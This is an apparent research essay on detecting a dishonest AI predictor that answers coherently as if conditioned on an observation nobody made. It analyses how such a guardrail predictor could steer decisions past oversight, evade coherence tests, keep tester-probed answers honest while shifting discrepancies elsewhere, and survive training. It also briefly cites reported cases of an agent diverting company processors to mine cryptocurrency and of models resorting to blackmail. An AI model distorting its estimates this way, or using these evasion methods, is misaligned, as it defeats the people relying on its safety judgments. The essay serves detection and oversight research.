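# Detecting an invented observation in a predictor from its answers to correlated questions

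## A predictor that answers as if something had been observed

A predictor is a trained neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. For the question "Will it rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030?" it might return 0.4. Statistical models have long done this for one kind of question, such as tomorrow's weather. A newer plan is to build a predictor that accepts any factual statement in ordinary language, including statements about the harm an action would do, and to let people or other AI systems act on its probabilities.

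A predictor with a goal of its own could distort its answers. The obvious way is to answer one question falsely, but that answer tends to conflict with its answers to related questions. A subtler way is to answer every question as though someone had made an observation that nobody made. The answers are then fully consistent with one another, but they may still disagree with the world, and a tester can look for that disagreement.

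### Conditioning and the honest posterior

Write P(A) for the probability of a statement A, and P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. The definition is a ratio,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and it makes sense only if P(B) is above zero. Moving from P(A) to P(A | B) is called conditioning on B. Since P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), the ratio turns into Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

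A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any data, and conditions it on everything observed to get a posterior. The honest posterior, written P from here on, is the prior conditioned on the data that somebody actually observed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models under consideration, and not on any preference about what happens after the answer is given. An honest answer can still be wrong because the data may be thin or the prior bad. For example, a predictor can honestly give 30% to something that then happens.

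An example with made-up numbers will serve throughout. Take a chemical compound whose safety is in doubt. T is the statement "the compound is toxic", and the honest posterior gives it 0.30. E is the statement "a replicated trial found no toxicity". The predictor's data contain no such result, so E is uncertain too. If the compound is toxic, a replicated trial would seldom miss it, so P(E | T) = 0.05. If the compound is harmless, a clean result is likely but not guaranteed, so P(E | not T) = 0.80. Then

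P(E) = 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.575

P(T | E) = 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.575 = 0.026.

A clean trial would lower the probability of toxicity from 30% to 2.6%. That is a reasonable answer from a predictor that has such a trial in its data, but it is a concern if the predictor gives the same answer without one.

### How a system that only answers questions could steer people

Safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Their appeal is that they can't act on the world directly, but their users act on the answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that this would make an oracle with real-world goals a concern. Their example is an oracle that maximises the long-run accuracy of its predictions, which it might do by making the world more predictable. They also point out that when forecasts are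 self-fulfilling, so that any of several predictions would come true if announced, even a purely predictive system in effect chooses among them. Bengio (2025), in the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gives a cruder case, a predictor whose biased answers lead its engineers to give it more computing power.

*Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to pursue this research, defines "implicit agency" as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify, and traces it to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, then pushes them to behave more like agents. The evidence LawZero cites includes an Alibaba agent that diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency, and models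 that resorted to blackmail in a staged experiment. These examples make it believable that a system could acquire an unplanned goal, but they are weak evidence about a network that learned only to estimate probabilities, because the systems involved were built by imitation and reward, and most of them were acting through tools.

The Bengio papers describe Scientist AI, a design that depends on such a network not picking up goals. Its central part is a predictor, and three of the predictor's features matter here.

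The first is the training target. The designers fix a dataset in advance and train the network towards the posterior on that dataset. Events after the system answers are never used as a reward in the same training run. The 2026 paper also bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are.

The second is how the data enter. A processing step marks each record either as a direct observation (a measurement, the output of a program, a proved theorem) or as a claim that somebody made. "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upward" enters as a true record of a statement, and the predictor has to estimate how probable the statement's content is. The trial in the toxicity example could enter either way. A published report of it would normally count as a claim, but the figures 0.05 and 0.80 are for the finding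 itself.

The third is the intended use as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action proposed by another AI system will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose an AI agent wants to order the compound for food packaging, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 10% chance of being toxic. The guardrail would block the order at an estimate of 0.30 but allow it at 0.026, so distorting this one number is enough to change the outcome. A predictor with a goal might therefore have a target answer, a particular answer that the distortion is meant to change.

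### Changing one answer, or changing the evidence behind all of them

Suppose the predictor reports 0.026 for T and leaves everything else alone. The middle column of the table shows the trouble this causes.

| Question | Honest posterior | Target answer changed alone | Every answer from P(. \| E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| not T | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.974 |
| E | 0.575 | 0.575 | 1 |
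| T, given E | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| T, given not E | 0.671 | 0.671 | undefined |
| T, recomputed from the three rows above | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.026 |

If the predictor changes only its answer for the target, its probabilities for T and not T add up to 0.726 instead of 1. It could fix that by raising its answer for not T, but the last row would still show a mismatch. By the law of total probability, P(T) must equal P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E), and the predictor's answers for the right side still give 0.30. Each fix leaves another mismatch until the predictor has changed every answer that bears on T.

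One such check is a coherence test, which measures whether the answers agree with one another under the rules of probability. The tester can run it without knowing the true answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) builds coherence tests for language models out of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone with inconsistent probabilities would accept and lose money on overall, whatever happened. The tests check whether the same event gets the same probability under different descriptions, whether the probabilities of a complete list of alternatives sum to 1, and whether an event ever gets a higher probability than something it implies.

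In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the answers of seven frontier language models follow the law of total probability. Potash gave each model short sets of records, such as the track record of a news source, and asked in separate calls for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful or careless, and the probability of the claim in each case. Potash then measured the gap between the direct answer and the one recombined from the other answers, in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the range). Average gaps ran from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In the toxicity example, changing the target answer alone opens a gap of 2.77, which would stand out against these averages.

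The last column of the table has no gap, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose P(E) is above zero, and let Q(A) = P(A | E) be the predictor's answer for every statement A.

- Q(A) is P(A and E) divided by P(E), a non-negative number over a positive one, so it is never negative.
- If A is certain, then Q(A) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P((A or B) and E) = P(A and E) + P(B and E). Dividing by P(E) gives Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B), and the same step works for an infinite list of exclusive statements.

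Those are the axioms of probability. Questions that come with a context B behave as well, because

Q(A | B) = Q(A and B) / Q(B) = P(A and B and E) / P(B and E) = P(A | B and E).

Every coherence test checks some consequence of these rules, so a predictor that answers exactly from P(. | E) passes all of them, including any devised later.

The honest posterior is the prior conditioned on a dataset, and P(. | E) is the same prior conditioned on that dataset plus one more record, the clean trial. An honest predictor that had really seen the trial would therefore give exactly the same answers as the dishonest one. A test that rejected the dishonest predictor would also reject this honest one, unless the tester knew something about the trial.

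The table has an "undefined" entry because, if the context says that no clean trial took place, the predictor is conditioning on something it treats as impossible. The ratio becomes 0/0, and the rules allow any answer. Bengio and colleagues noted this gap in 2025 for a different reason, that a free choice of answer leaves room for hidden influence, and they suggest that a guardrail should refuse questions with impossible or nearly impossible premises. The gap does not help a coherence test, since the impossible case has weight zero in every sum. In the 2026 version, the network returns only numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of E would be something like 0.999. The answers would then blend P(. | E) and P(. | not E), and a blend of two coherent sets of probabilities is coherent.

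The 2026 paper considers a predictor whose harmful safety judgments fit one another and a "cover story". Bengio and colleagues expect that staying coherent while steering towards harm would generally conflict with constraints on paraphrase, entailment and contradiction. This seems right for a single false answer, but the argument above shows that it fails for an invented observation, meaning an E that the predictor treats as observed though nobody observed it. It fails because the same constraints hold in P(. | E) as in P. The full training objective still penalizes such a predictor, since only the honest posterior brings the objective to zero, but the penalty has to come from something other than internal consistency.

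Removing the predictor's memory does not help either. In both papers, the predictor answers each query with no record of earlier ones, which should make it hard to keep improvised lies consistent across questions. But it can answer consistently from an invented observation without such a record, because E can be stored in the network's weights and each answer can be derived from it separately.

Any coherent set of answers Q over a finite number of possible states of the world can be produced by conditioning P on some invented observation, as long as Q gives no weight to states that P rules out. The construction adds to the model an event E whose probability in each state is proportional to Q/P, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Conditioning P on E then returns Q exactly, although E may be so contrived that no short sentence would describe it.

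### Checking the answers against facts

Coherent answers can be wrong in practice as well as in the algebra. Potash found that within each of the seven models, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, so incoherence is a useful warning sign, but coherence is much weaker evidence of accuracy. On items where a model's two answers agreed to within 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answer still missed the true probability by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. Those were ordinary mistakes with no goal behind them, but they show that passing a coherence test does little to guarantee accuracy.

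Nobody can construct a Dutch book against P(. | E) from the predictor's answers alone, but someone who knows that E is false, or knows some of the facts that E makes improbable, can still win money from it. The predictor has raised its probability for whatever a clean replicated trial would make more likely, perhaps a marketing licence or a large order from a manufacturer, and lowered it for whatever such a trial would make less likely, such as reports of illness among factory workers. If the licence was refused and the workers fell ill, the predictor's probability will have been too high for the licence and too low for the illness, and an invented clean trial would explain both errors.

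A ripple is a change in the predictor's answers to questions other than the target, and a probe is a question asked to look for one. A probe is useful only if the tester can check its answer, either against established facts or against held-out answers, which are true answers the tester knows but that were absent from the training data. The size of a ripple depends on how closely the probe is tied to E. The tester usually does not know what E is, so choosing probes involves some guesswork. A direct question about E would be the most revealing, because the predictor would answer 1 where the honest posterior gives 0.575, but the tester would have to think of asking it.

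This is a proposed test for a hypothetical failure. There was no finished Scientist AI to try it on as of November 2026, when Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, were still building the system. The argument so far also gives no reason to think that a predictor would be dishonest in this particular way. It shows that if one were, a tester using only coherence tests would miss it.

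Checking answers against the facts will not expose the predictor if E happens to be true. In the example, the honest posterior gives a 57.5% chance that a clean trial exists. If one does, answers from P(. | E) will tend to be closer to the facts than honest ones, and the predictor will look unusually well informed. It would still be dishonest in the sense above, because nothing in its data supports E. To catch it, a tester would need to know what answers the honest posterior would give. Nobody can compute those exactly for a system of this size, so the tester would have to use answers from a separately built reference predictor instead.

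## How an invented observation changes correlated answers

A predictor that answers from P(. | E) changes its answer on every statement correlated with E. How far each answer moves follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any statement B that the tester asks about without adding a context,

P(B | E) − P(B) = [P(B and E) − P(B) × P(E)] / P(E) = Cov(B, E) / P(E).

The bracket is the covariance of B and E, written Cov(B, E). It is the probability that both statements are true, minus what that probability would be if they were independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. For toxicity in the running example, the covariance is 0.015 − 0.30 × 0.575 = −0.1575. Dividing by 0.575 gives −0.274, which is the change from 0.300 to 0.026.

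The shift has the same sign as the covariance, which is positive for the marketing licence and negative for illness among factory workers. If the covariance is zero, as it presumably is between the trial and next month's rainfall in Montreal, the answer doesn't change, and a tester can learn nothing about E from any number of such questions.

A second form of the formula is better for judging size. P(B) is a weighted average of P(B | E) and P(B | not E), and substituting that average gives

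P(B | E) − P(B) = P(not E) × [P(B | E) − P(B | not E)].

The term in brackets measures how much B depends on E, and it lies between −1 and 1. The factor in front measures how unexpected E was. If the honest posterior gives E a probability of 99%, inventing E cannot move any answer by more than one percentage point. In the example, the honest posterior gives E a probability of 57.5%, so the limit is 42.5 percentage points.

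Conditioning on E can also multiply a probability by at most 1 / P(E), or 1.74 in the example, because P(B and E) is never larger than P(B). This limit on ratios applies only to increases. To raise an answer from 1% to 50%, a predictor would have to invent an event with an honest probability of 2% or less. Lowering an answer often takes a less surprising event. To lower toxicity from 0.30 to 0.026, the predictor has to raise "not toxic" from 0.70 to 0.974, and an event with a probability as high as 0.72 can do that. Hiding a danger that was already fairly improbable therefore takes a less surprising invention than making up a danger, and less surprising inventions change the answers to correlated questions less.

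### The largest ripple is at the invented event

P(E | E) is 1, so the predictor's answer on E itself rises by 1 − P(E), which here is 42.5 points, from 0.575 to 1. Without a context, no other answer can move further, because the second formula multiplies 1 − P(E) by a factor no larger than 1.

The answers for statements closely related to E can move nearly as far as the answer for E itself. If E implies a statement, such as "somebody has run a trial of this compound", the answer for that statement also goes to 1. Likely consequences of E become more probable too. Suppose the probability that a medical journal has reported a clean trial is 0.9 if such a trial exists and 0.1 if it doesn't (the journal might have made a mistake, or reported a trial that nobody replicated). The honest answer for the journal report is then 0.56, and the distorted one is 0.90. The answers for causes of E also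 rise. If an ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts, and would have approved one with probability 0.5 even where no clean result followed, the answer for the approval goes from 0.79 to 1.

The answer about the journal report moves by 34 points, while the answer about toxicity, which the distortion is meant to change, moves by 27. A tester who asked only about toxicity and its effects would miss the largest distortion.

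But questions that assume E can't distinguish an honest predictor from a dishonest one. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) describes ordinary conditioning as "rigid", meaning that learning E sets its probability to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged. Both predictors therefore answer 0.026 when asked, "How likely is toxicity, given a clean replicated trial?" A tester has to ask whether the trial happened, without assuming in the question that it did.

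### Ripples along a chain

The tester usually does not know what E is, so most probes will be about events only indirectly linked to it. For example, a chain of effects might start with whether the compound is toxic. Exposed workers show raised liver enzymes with probability 0.7 if it is toxic and 0.1 if it is harmless. A regulator issues a warning with probability 0.6 if enzymes are raised and 0.1 if they are not. A manufacturer changes its supplier with probability 0.5 after a warning and 0.3 otherwise.

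We assume for now that each of these depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. This is called screening off. A screens off B from E if, once we know whether A is true, learning E doesn't change the probability of B. In symbols, P(B | A and E) = P(B | A), and the same holds with "not A" in place of A.

Let B be one statement in the chain and B' the next, and suppose B screens off B' from E. Then

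P(B' | E) = P(B' | B) × P(B | E) + P(B' | not B) × P(not B | E)

P(B') = P(B' | B) × P(B) + P(B' | not B) × P(not B).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

P(B' | E) − P(B') = [P(B' | B) − P(B' | not B)] × [P(B | E) − P(B)].

Each step from B to B' multiplies the shift in probability by P(B' | B) − P(B' | not B), the difference B makes to the probability of B'. Unless B completely determines B', this factor has an absolute value below 1, so the shift shrinks.

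| Statement | Factor from the row above | Honest posterior | Answer from P(. \| E) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trial (E) | | 0.575 | 1 | +0.425 |
| Compound is toxic (T) | −0.645 | 0.300 | 0.026 | −0.274 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 0.6 | 0.280 | 0.116 | −0.164 |
| Regulator's warning | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.158 | −0.082 |
| Change of supplier | 0.2 | 0.348 | 0.332 | −0.016 |

By the last row, the invented observation has changed the answer by 1.6 percentage points. Nobody would notice that in a single answer. A later section gives the number of checked outcomes needed to detect it.

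Whether a question is "far" from the invented observation depends more on the strength of the links between them than on their number. A chain of five links, each with a factor of 0.9, passes on 59% of a shift, while the single link from the warning to the supplier passes on 20%.

Ripples also shrink under measures other than the difference in probability. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji list thirteen measures philosophers have proposed for how strongly one statement supports another, including the covariance and the plain difference. They prove that support falls at every step on all thirteen, as long as each statement supports the next, screening off holds and no statement in the chain implies its neighbour. They add that the theorem does not show how fast support falls. For instance, if support is measured by the ratio P(B | E) / P(B), E can make a middle statement 100,000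 times more probable, and that statement can make B 100,000 times more probable, yet E may make B only about 1% more probable. This can happen because the middle statement may remain very improbable even after such a rise.

Information theorists have a more general version of the same factor. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey results on how differences between distributions shrink as they pass through noisy steps. For quantities with more than two values, the factor becomes an upper limit, Dobrushin's coefficient. This is the largest gap between the distributions that the next quantity would have under any two values of the current one.

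Real effects rarely follow a single line, and Polyanskiy and Wu also give a limit for networks with several routes. Suppose we keep each statement in the network with a probability equal to its coefficient and delete it otherwise. The fraction of the original shift that reaches the far end is at most the probability that an unbroken path remains.

Suppose the manufacturer also runs a test, which fails with probability 0.6 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it isn't, and that a warning and a failed test each add 0.2 to the probability of a change of supplier. The supplier statement then has a coefficient of 0.4, the difference between both happening and neither. The route through the enzymes and the warning survives with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the route through the test with probability 0.5, so at least one survives with probability 0.65. The ripple can therefore be at most 0.4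 × 0.65 = 0.26 of the shift in toxicity. The actual figure is 0.16, which makes the ripple 4.4 points, compared with 1.6 without the test. An answer that several routes lead to can therefore be a better probe than its distance suggests.

Information shrinks faster than the shift. Polyanskiy and Wu consider a link that passes on a truth value but flips it with probability δ. The link multiplies shifts by at most 1 − 2δ. It multiplies mutual information, the average amount learned about one quantity by observing another, by at most (1 − 2δ)². With δ = 0.2, the limits are 0.6 and 0.36. The number of answers a tester needs therefore grows quickly as probes get more distant.

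### When the chain breaks

All of this depends on screening off, and Roche and Shogenji give playing-card examples of what happens without it. Suppose one card is drawn from a standard deck. Learning that the card is a heart makes a red jack more likely (from 1/26 to 1/13), and learning that it is a red jack makes a diamond more likely (from 1/4 to 1/2). But learning that the card is a heart rules out a diamond, even though both links are positive.

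An invented observation can also change the probability of a distant statement more than that of a nearby one. Suppose the invented observation E is "the card is a jack, queen or king, or the ace of hearts". E raises the probability of a heart only from 1/4 to 4/13. It raises the probability of "a king, a queen or the ace of hearts" from 9/52 to 9/13, even though one would naturally place that statement further from E.

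Something similar is likely in the toxicity example, because regulators read trials. Suppose the overall warning rates are still 0.6 with raised enzymes and 0.1 without, but the regulator is more relaxed when a clean trial exists, with rates of 0.3 and 0.02. The answer on the warning then falls from 0.240 to 0.052. Up to rounding, 8.2 points of this 18.8-point fall come through the enzymes and 10.5 come directly from the trial. The answer on the warning now changes more than the answer on the enzymes, even though the warning is one step later in the chain. The chain is a good guide to the physical effects of toxicity but a poor guide to the actions of people who would have heard about E.

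### How the context of a question changes the ripple

The context that comes with a question can remove a ripple or create one.

The distortion disappears when the context includes a fact that screens off the invented observation. When asked about the workers' enzymes, the honest and dishonest predictors both answer 0.7 if the context says "the compound is toxic" and 0.1 if it says "the compound is harmless". Likewise, once the context includes the raised enzymes, both give 0.6 for the warning in the original chain. A tester who supplies the relevant facts may therefore hide the distortion.

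The opposite effect, called explaining away, arises when two independent causes can produce the same result. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the example, which it credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, of a burglar alarm that small earthquakes sometimes set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could explain the ringing.

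For the workers, the second cause might be an outbreak of hepatitis, with a probability of 0.10, independent of both the compound and the trial. If the compound is toxic, raised enzymes have probability 0.88 with an outbreak and 0.68 without. If it is harmless, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05. Weighting by the probability of an outbreak gives averages of 0.7 for a toxic compound and 0.1 for a harmless one, so the earlier results don't change.

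With no context, both predictors give a hepatitis outbreak a probability of 0.10. Its covariance with E is zero, so the invented observation doesn't change the answer. The answers differ once the context says that the workers' enzymes are raised. Given raised enzymes, the probability of an outbreak is 0.126 if the compound is toxic and 0.55 if it is harmless. The honest predictor now gives toxicity a probability of 0.75 and answers 0.232. The dishonest predictor gives toxicity a probability of only 0.158, which makes hepatitis a more likely explanation for the enzymes, and answers 0.483.

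That is a shift of 25 points on a question where the answer had not shifted before, and it is larger than the shift on the enzymes themselves. This suggests that a tester should look for facts that fit poorly with the invented observation and ask the predictor to explain them. To check the answer, the tester needs a factory where the workers really had raised enzymes and someone tested them for hepatitis.

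### The smallest ripple that will do

Inventing a clean trial is a clumsy way to change the answer on toxicity, because a trial also implies journal reports and ethics approvals. A predictor might be able to change that answer while disturbing its other answers less. How small can the disturbance be if the answers are to remain coherent?

The answer needs a measure of the total disturbance. A common choice is relative entropy. For a distribution Q of distorted answers and the honest posterior P, it is

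D(Q, P) = sum over all possible states s of Q(s) × log[Q(s) / P(s)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Now fix the distorted probability of toxicity at some value q, write p for the honest one, and split the sum into the states where T is true and the states where it is false:

D(Q, P) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q × D(Q given T, P given T) + (1 − q) × D(Q given not T, P given not T).

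The first two terms depend only on q and p, so the predictor cannot reduce them. The last two are never negative, and they vanish exactly when Q agrees with P on everything conditional on T and on everything conditional on not T. The least disturbing choice is therefore

Q(B) = q × P(B | T) + (1 − q) × P(B | not T) for every statement B.

This is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for experiences that change the probability of something without making it certain. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) gives the example of someone trying to make out the colour of a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room. The rule changes the probability of each colour by as much as the glimpse warrants, keeps all the probabilities conditional on the colour fixed, and calculates every other probability from these.

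Under Jeffrey's rule, every other answer given without a context moves by

Q(B) − P(B) = (q − p) × [P(B | T) − P(B | not T)],

which is the chain formula again with T as the starting point. It follows that no answer moves further than the target. It also follows that the lower rows of the table, from the enzymes to the supplier, already show the minimum ripple for q = 0.026. The trial bears on those three statements only through toxicity, and an invented observation that bears on other matters only through T gives exactly Jeffrey's rule for them.

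The extra disturbance from the trial is in the answers about the trial itself and its surroundings. Relative entropy measures the total disturbance. Conditioning on E multiplies the probability of every state consistent with E by 1 / P(E), so the relative entropy is log[1 / P(E)]. For the clean trial, this is 0.553, using natural logarithms. Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer on toxicity with a relative entropy of 0.258, so a bit more than half of the disturbance was unnecessary.

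The minimum applies to the total disturbance, so a single correlated answer can stay at its honest value. For instance, the predictor can coherently give toxicity 0.026 and keep its answer on raised enzymes at the honest 0.280 if it raises the probability of raised enzymes in workers exposed to a harmless compound from 0.10 to 0.269. In effect, the invented observation now includes some other cause of liver trouble. The answer to the unconditional question no longer changes, but the answer to the conditional question shifts by 17 points, and the total disturbance rises from 0.258 to 0.369. A predictor that knew which questions a tester would ask could therefore keep those answers honest, if it could move the discrepancy to questions the tester wouldn't ask.

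A predictor can also reduce the ripple by shifting its answer less. An answer of 0.026 is well below the guardrail's limit of 10%, and stopping at 0.10 would cut the ripples on the enzymes, the warning and the supplier to 12, 6 and 1.2 points. If the honest probability of toxicity had been 0.12, a shift of two points would have been enough, and under Jeffrey's rule no other answer given without a context would have moved by more than that. This kind of distortion is hardest to see in borderline cases. It also does the least harm per decision in those cases, because the honest estimate was already close to acceptable, but a guardrail that makes many decisions could let many such cases through.

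### Evidence that nobody can name

Jeffrey's rule gives the updated answers but doesn't establish whether any observation would produce them. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) supplies such an observation through a method called virtual evidence. The method adds an event V to the model, defined only by how strongly it favours one answer over another, and then conditions on V in the ordinary way.

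The strength of V is a likelihood ratio, the probability of V under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. This ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability of a statement divided by the probability of its negation. The honest odds of toxicity are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. If V is one sixteenth as probable when the compound is toxic as when it is harmless, the same ratio as for the clean trial (0.05 / 0.80), the odds fall to 0.027, a probability of 0.026. Every other answer then follows by Jeffrey's rule.

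Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method can seem to conflict because they give different probabilities for the same description of the evidence. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Somebody reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it was positive. The probability of disease is then 12% under Jeffrey's rule and 3% under Pearl's method.

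Jeffrey's rule treats the 80% as the final probability of a positive result. Pearl's method treats it as the strength of the glimpse, a ratio of 4 to 1, and combines it with the roughly 6% of tests that come out positive, which gives a positive result a probability of roughly 20%. Jacobs quotes Chan and Darwiche (2003), who analysed both methods in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, as saying that the methods differ in how one specifies the evidence. Only Jeffrey's number already includes the earlier beliefs. With the right choice of number, either method can reproduce the other's result, as they do for the compound.

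The distinction matters when new data arrive. Jacobs points out that the order of updates can change the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's method. Virtual evidence therefore behaves like one more record in the dataset, and other records can outweigh it. Suppose a new study is eight times as probable if the compound is toxic. The probability of toxicity rises from 0.30 to 0.77 without the virtual evidence, but from 0.026 to 0.18 with it, which is much too low but still above the guardrail's 10% limit. To stay below that limit whatever happened, a predictor would need stronger virtual evidence or a new invented observation each time.

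Virtual evidence is a simple case of the contrived events that can produce almost any coherent set of distorted answers. Huttegger traces that result to a 1982 theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. In its general form, the theorem requires that the ratio Q/P never exceed some constant. The event's probability is at most one over the smallest such constant. For toxicity at 0.026, that constant is 1.39, so the probability can be as high as 0.72. Virtual evidence can therefore be less surprising than the clean trial, which has probability 0.575.

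Huttegger stresses that the reasoner need not be able to express the event, which belongs to a larger model. He discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms that fits a neural network rather well. An engineer watches an automaton's probabilities shift in ways that match no evidence the engineer can identify, but in the automaton's machine language the shift is ordinary conditioning.

Virtual evidence is considerably harder for a tester to detect than an invented clean trial. With the clean trial, the tester could have asked whether the trial existed, and the answer would have moved by 42.5 points. The tester could also have asked about related journal reports and ethics approvals. With virtual evidence, the tester can't ask about V, and V is correlated with other things only through toxicity. Among questions asked without a context, the largest change is 27 points, on the target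 itself, which is the answer whose truth is in doubt. The answer on whether a clean trial exists rises by 20.5 points, from 0.575 to 0.780, because a harmless compound makes such a trial more likely, and the answer on the enzymes falls by 16 points. A well-chosen context can still reveal a larger change, as the raised enzymes did for hepatitis. If a target has few known causes or effects, the tester may find almost no change in other answers.

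These correlated changes also complicate an argument for expecting such predictors to be rare. Bengio and colleagues reason that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that such coordinated patterns are uncommon among the networks from which training starts. An invented observation would require thousands of answers to shift together by the right amounts, but a single likelihood ratio determines all of those shifts. If a network already derives its answers about enzymes, warnings and suppliers from an internal estimate of toxicity, changing that estimate could shift them all. The number of affected answers would then greatly overstate how many separate things had to go wrong.

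## What training penalises and what it leaves free

If one wrong internal estimate can shift thousands of answers, training should penalise some of those shifts. An invented observation makes the predictor give too low a probability to some of the facts recorded in the training data, which raises its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In this sense, training already checks for such shifts against every record in the dataset. An invented observation can persist through training if it mostly shifts answers to questions about which the data contain little information.

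### What an invented observation adds to the loss

We can calculate the added loss exactly in an idealised case. Write P0 for the prior and D for the whole dataset. Suppose the predictor goes through the records once and estimates the probability of each from the records before it. Its loss on each record is minus the logarithm of that estimate. The product of the estimates is P0(D), so the losses add up to −log P0(D). For a predictor that treats E as observed from the start, they add up to −log P0(D | E). Bayes' rule turns the difference into

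log P0(D) − log P0(D | E) = log[P0(E) / P(E)],

where P(E) is the honest posterior probability of E, as before.

The added loss is therefore positive only if the data have made E less probable than it was under the prior. Suppose the prior gave a clean trial of the compound a probability of 0.70 and the data lowered this to 0.575. Inventing the trial then adds log(0.70 / 0.575) = 0.197, in natural logarithms, to the total loss over the dataset. If the data leave the probability of E unchanged, inventing it adds nothing. If the data have made E more probable but not certain, the predictor that invents E has a lower loss than the honest one.

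P0(E) cannot exceed 1, so the added loss cannot exceed log[1 / P(E)]. For the clean trial, this limit is 0.553, the same as the relative entropy of the distorted answers. Spread over a million records, it is less than a millionth per record, which would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two training runs. Training is much better at removing inventions that the data contradict. If a sweeping claim about the safety of packaging had a prior probability of 1%, and recorded poisonings cut that to one in a trillion, inventing the claim would add 23 to the loss.

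The calculation assumes that the predictor estimates each record before learning from it. Neural networks often train on the same data many times and can memorise them. A memorised record no longer tests the predictor, because P(. | E) is conditioned on the data as well as E and so gives every recorded fact a probability of 1, as the honest posterior does.

An experiment on language models also suggests that lowering the loss does not in itself favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, counting every error that could have occurred. Copying the frequencies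 in the data would have given 50%. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. (The false solutions were slightly shorter, which accounts for most of the shortfall below 50%.)

Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The largest model gave the correct solution 55.6% against that rule, and nobody has explained why. Krestnikov had expected models to prefer whichever set of answers was easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not. These experiments don't test invented observations directly, because the false rules appeared in half of the training solutions. They do show that training may keep both a consistent falsehood and the truth if the records support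 them equally well.

### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues do not rely on the data alone. Their predictor would give exactly the honest posterior at the lowest possible loss, but real training does not reach that loss. Their 2026 safety argument is about the imperfect predictors that training might produce instead.

Danger is defined relative to a fixed harmful event H, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that always declines to answer. The probabilities in this comparison come from the honest posterior.

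The argument begins with the claim that H is hard to bring about. The predictor must underestimate harm either on many questions or very badly, because one mistaken answer is not enough. The underestimates must also fit together, since each has to let through a step that the harmful plan needs.

Bengio and colleagues next claim that predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare. They consider the networks that random initialisation could produce, before any training, and sort them into narrow bands by loss. Networks in the same band disagree with the honest posterior by about the same amount overall, but most of them have errors scattered over questions unrelated to H. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.

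Training has no signal that favours dangerous networks, because it never rewards an answer for its later consequences. It can still favour some networks over others in the same band, and might favour dangerous ones by accident. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous networks in any band.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before, and the fraction before is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

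probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If R_shell were one in a thousand, the same C_bad would give a limit of 1, which any probability satisfies. The limit depends on both numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

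They illustrate the scale with a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm might require it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

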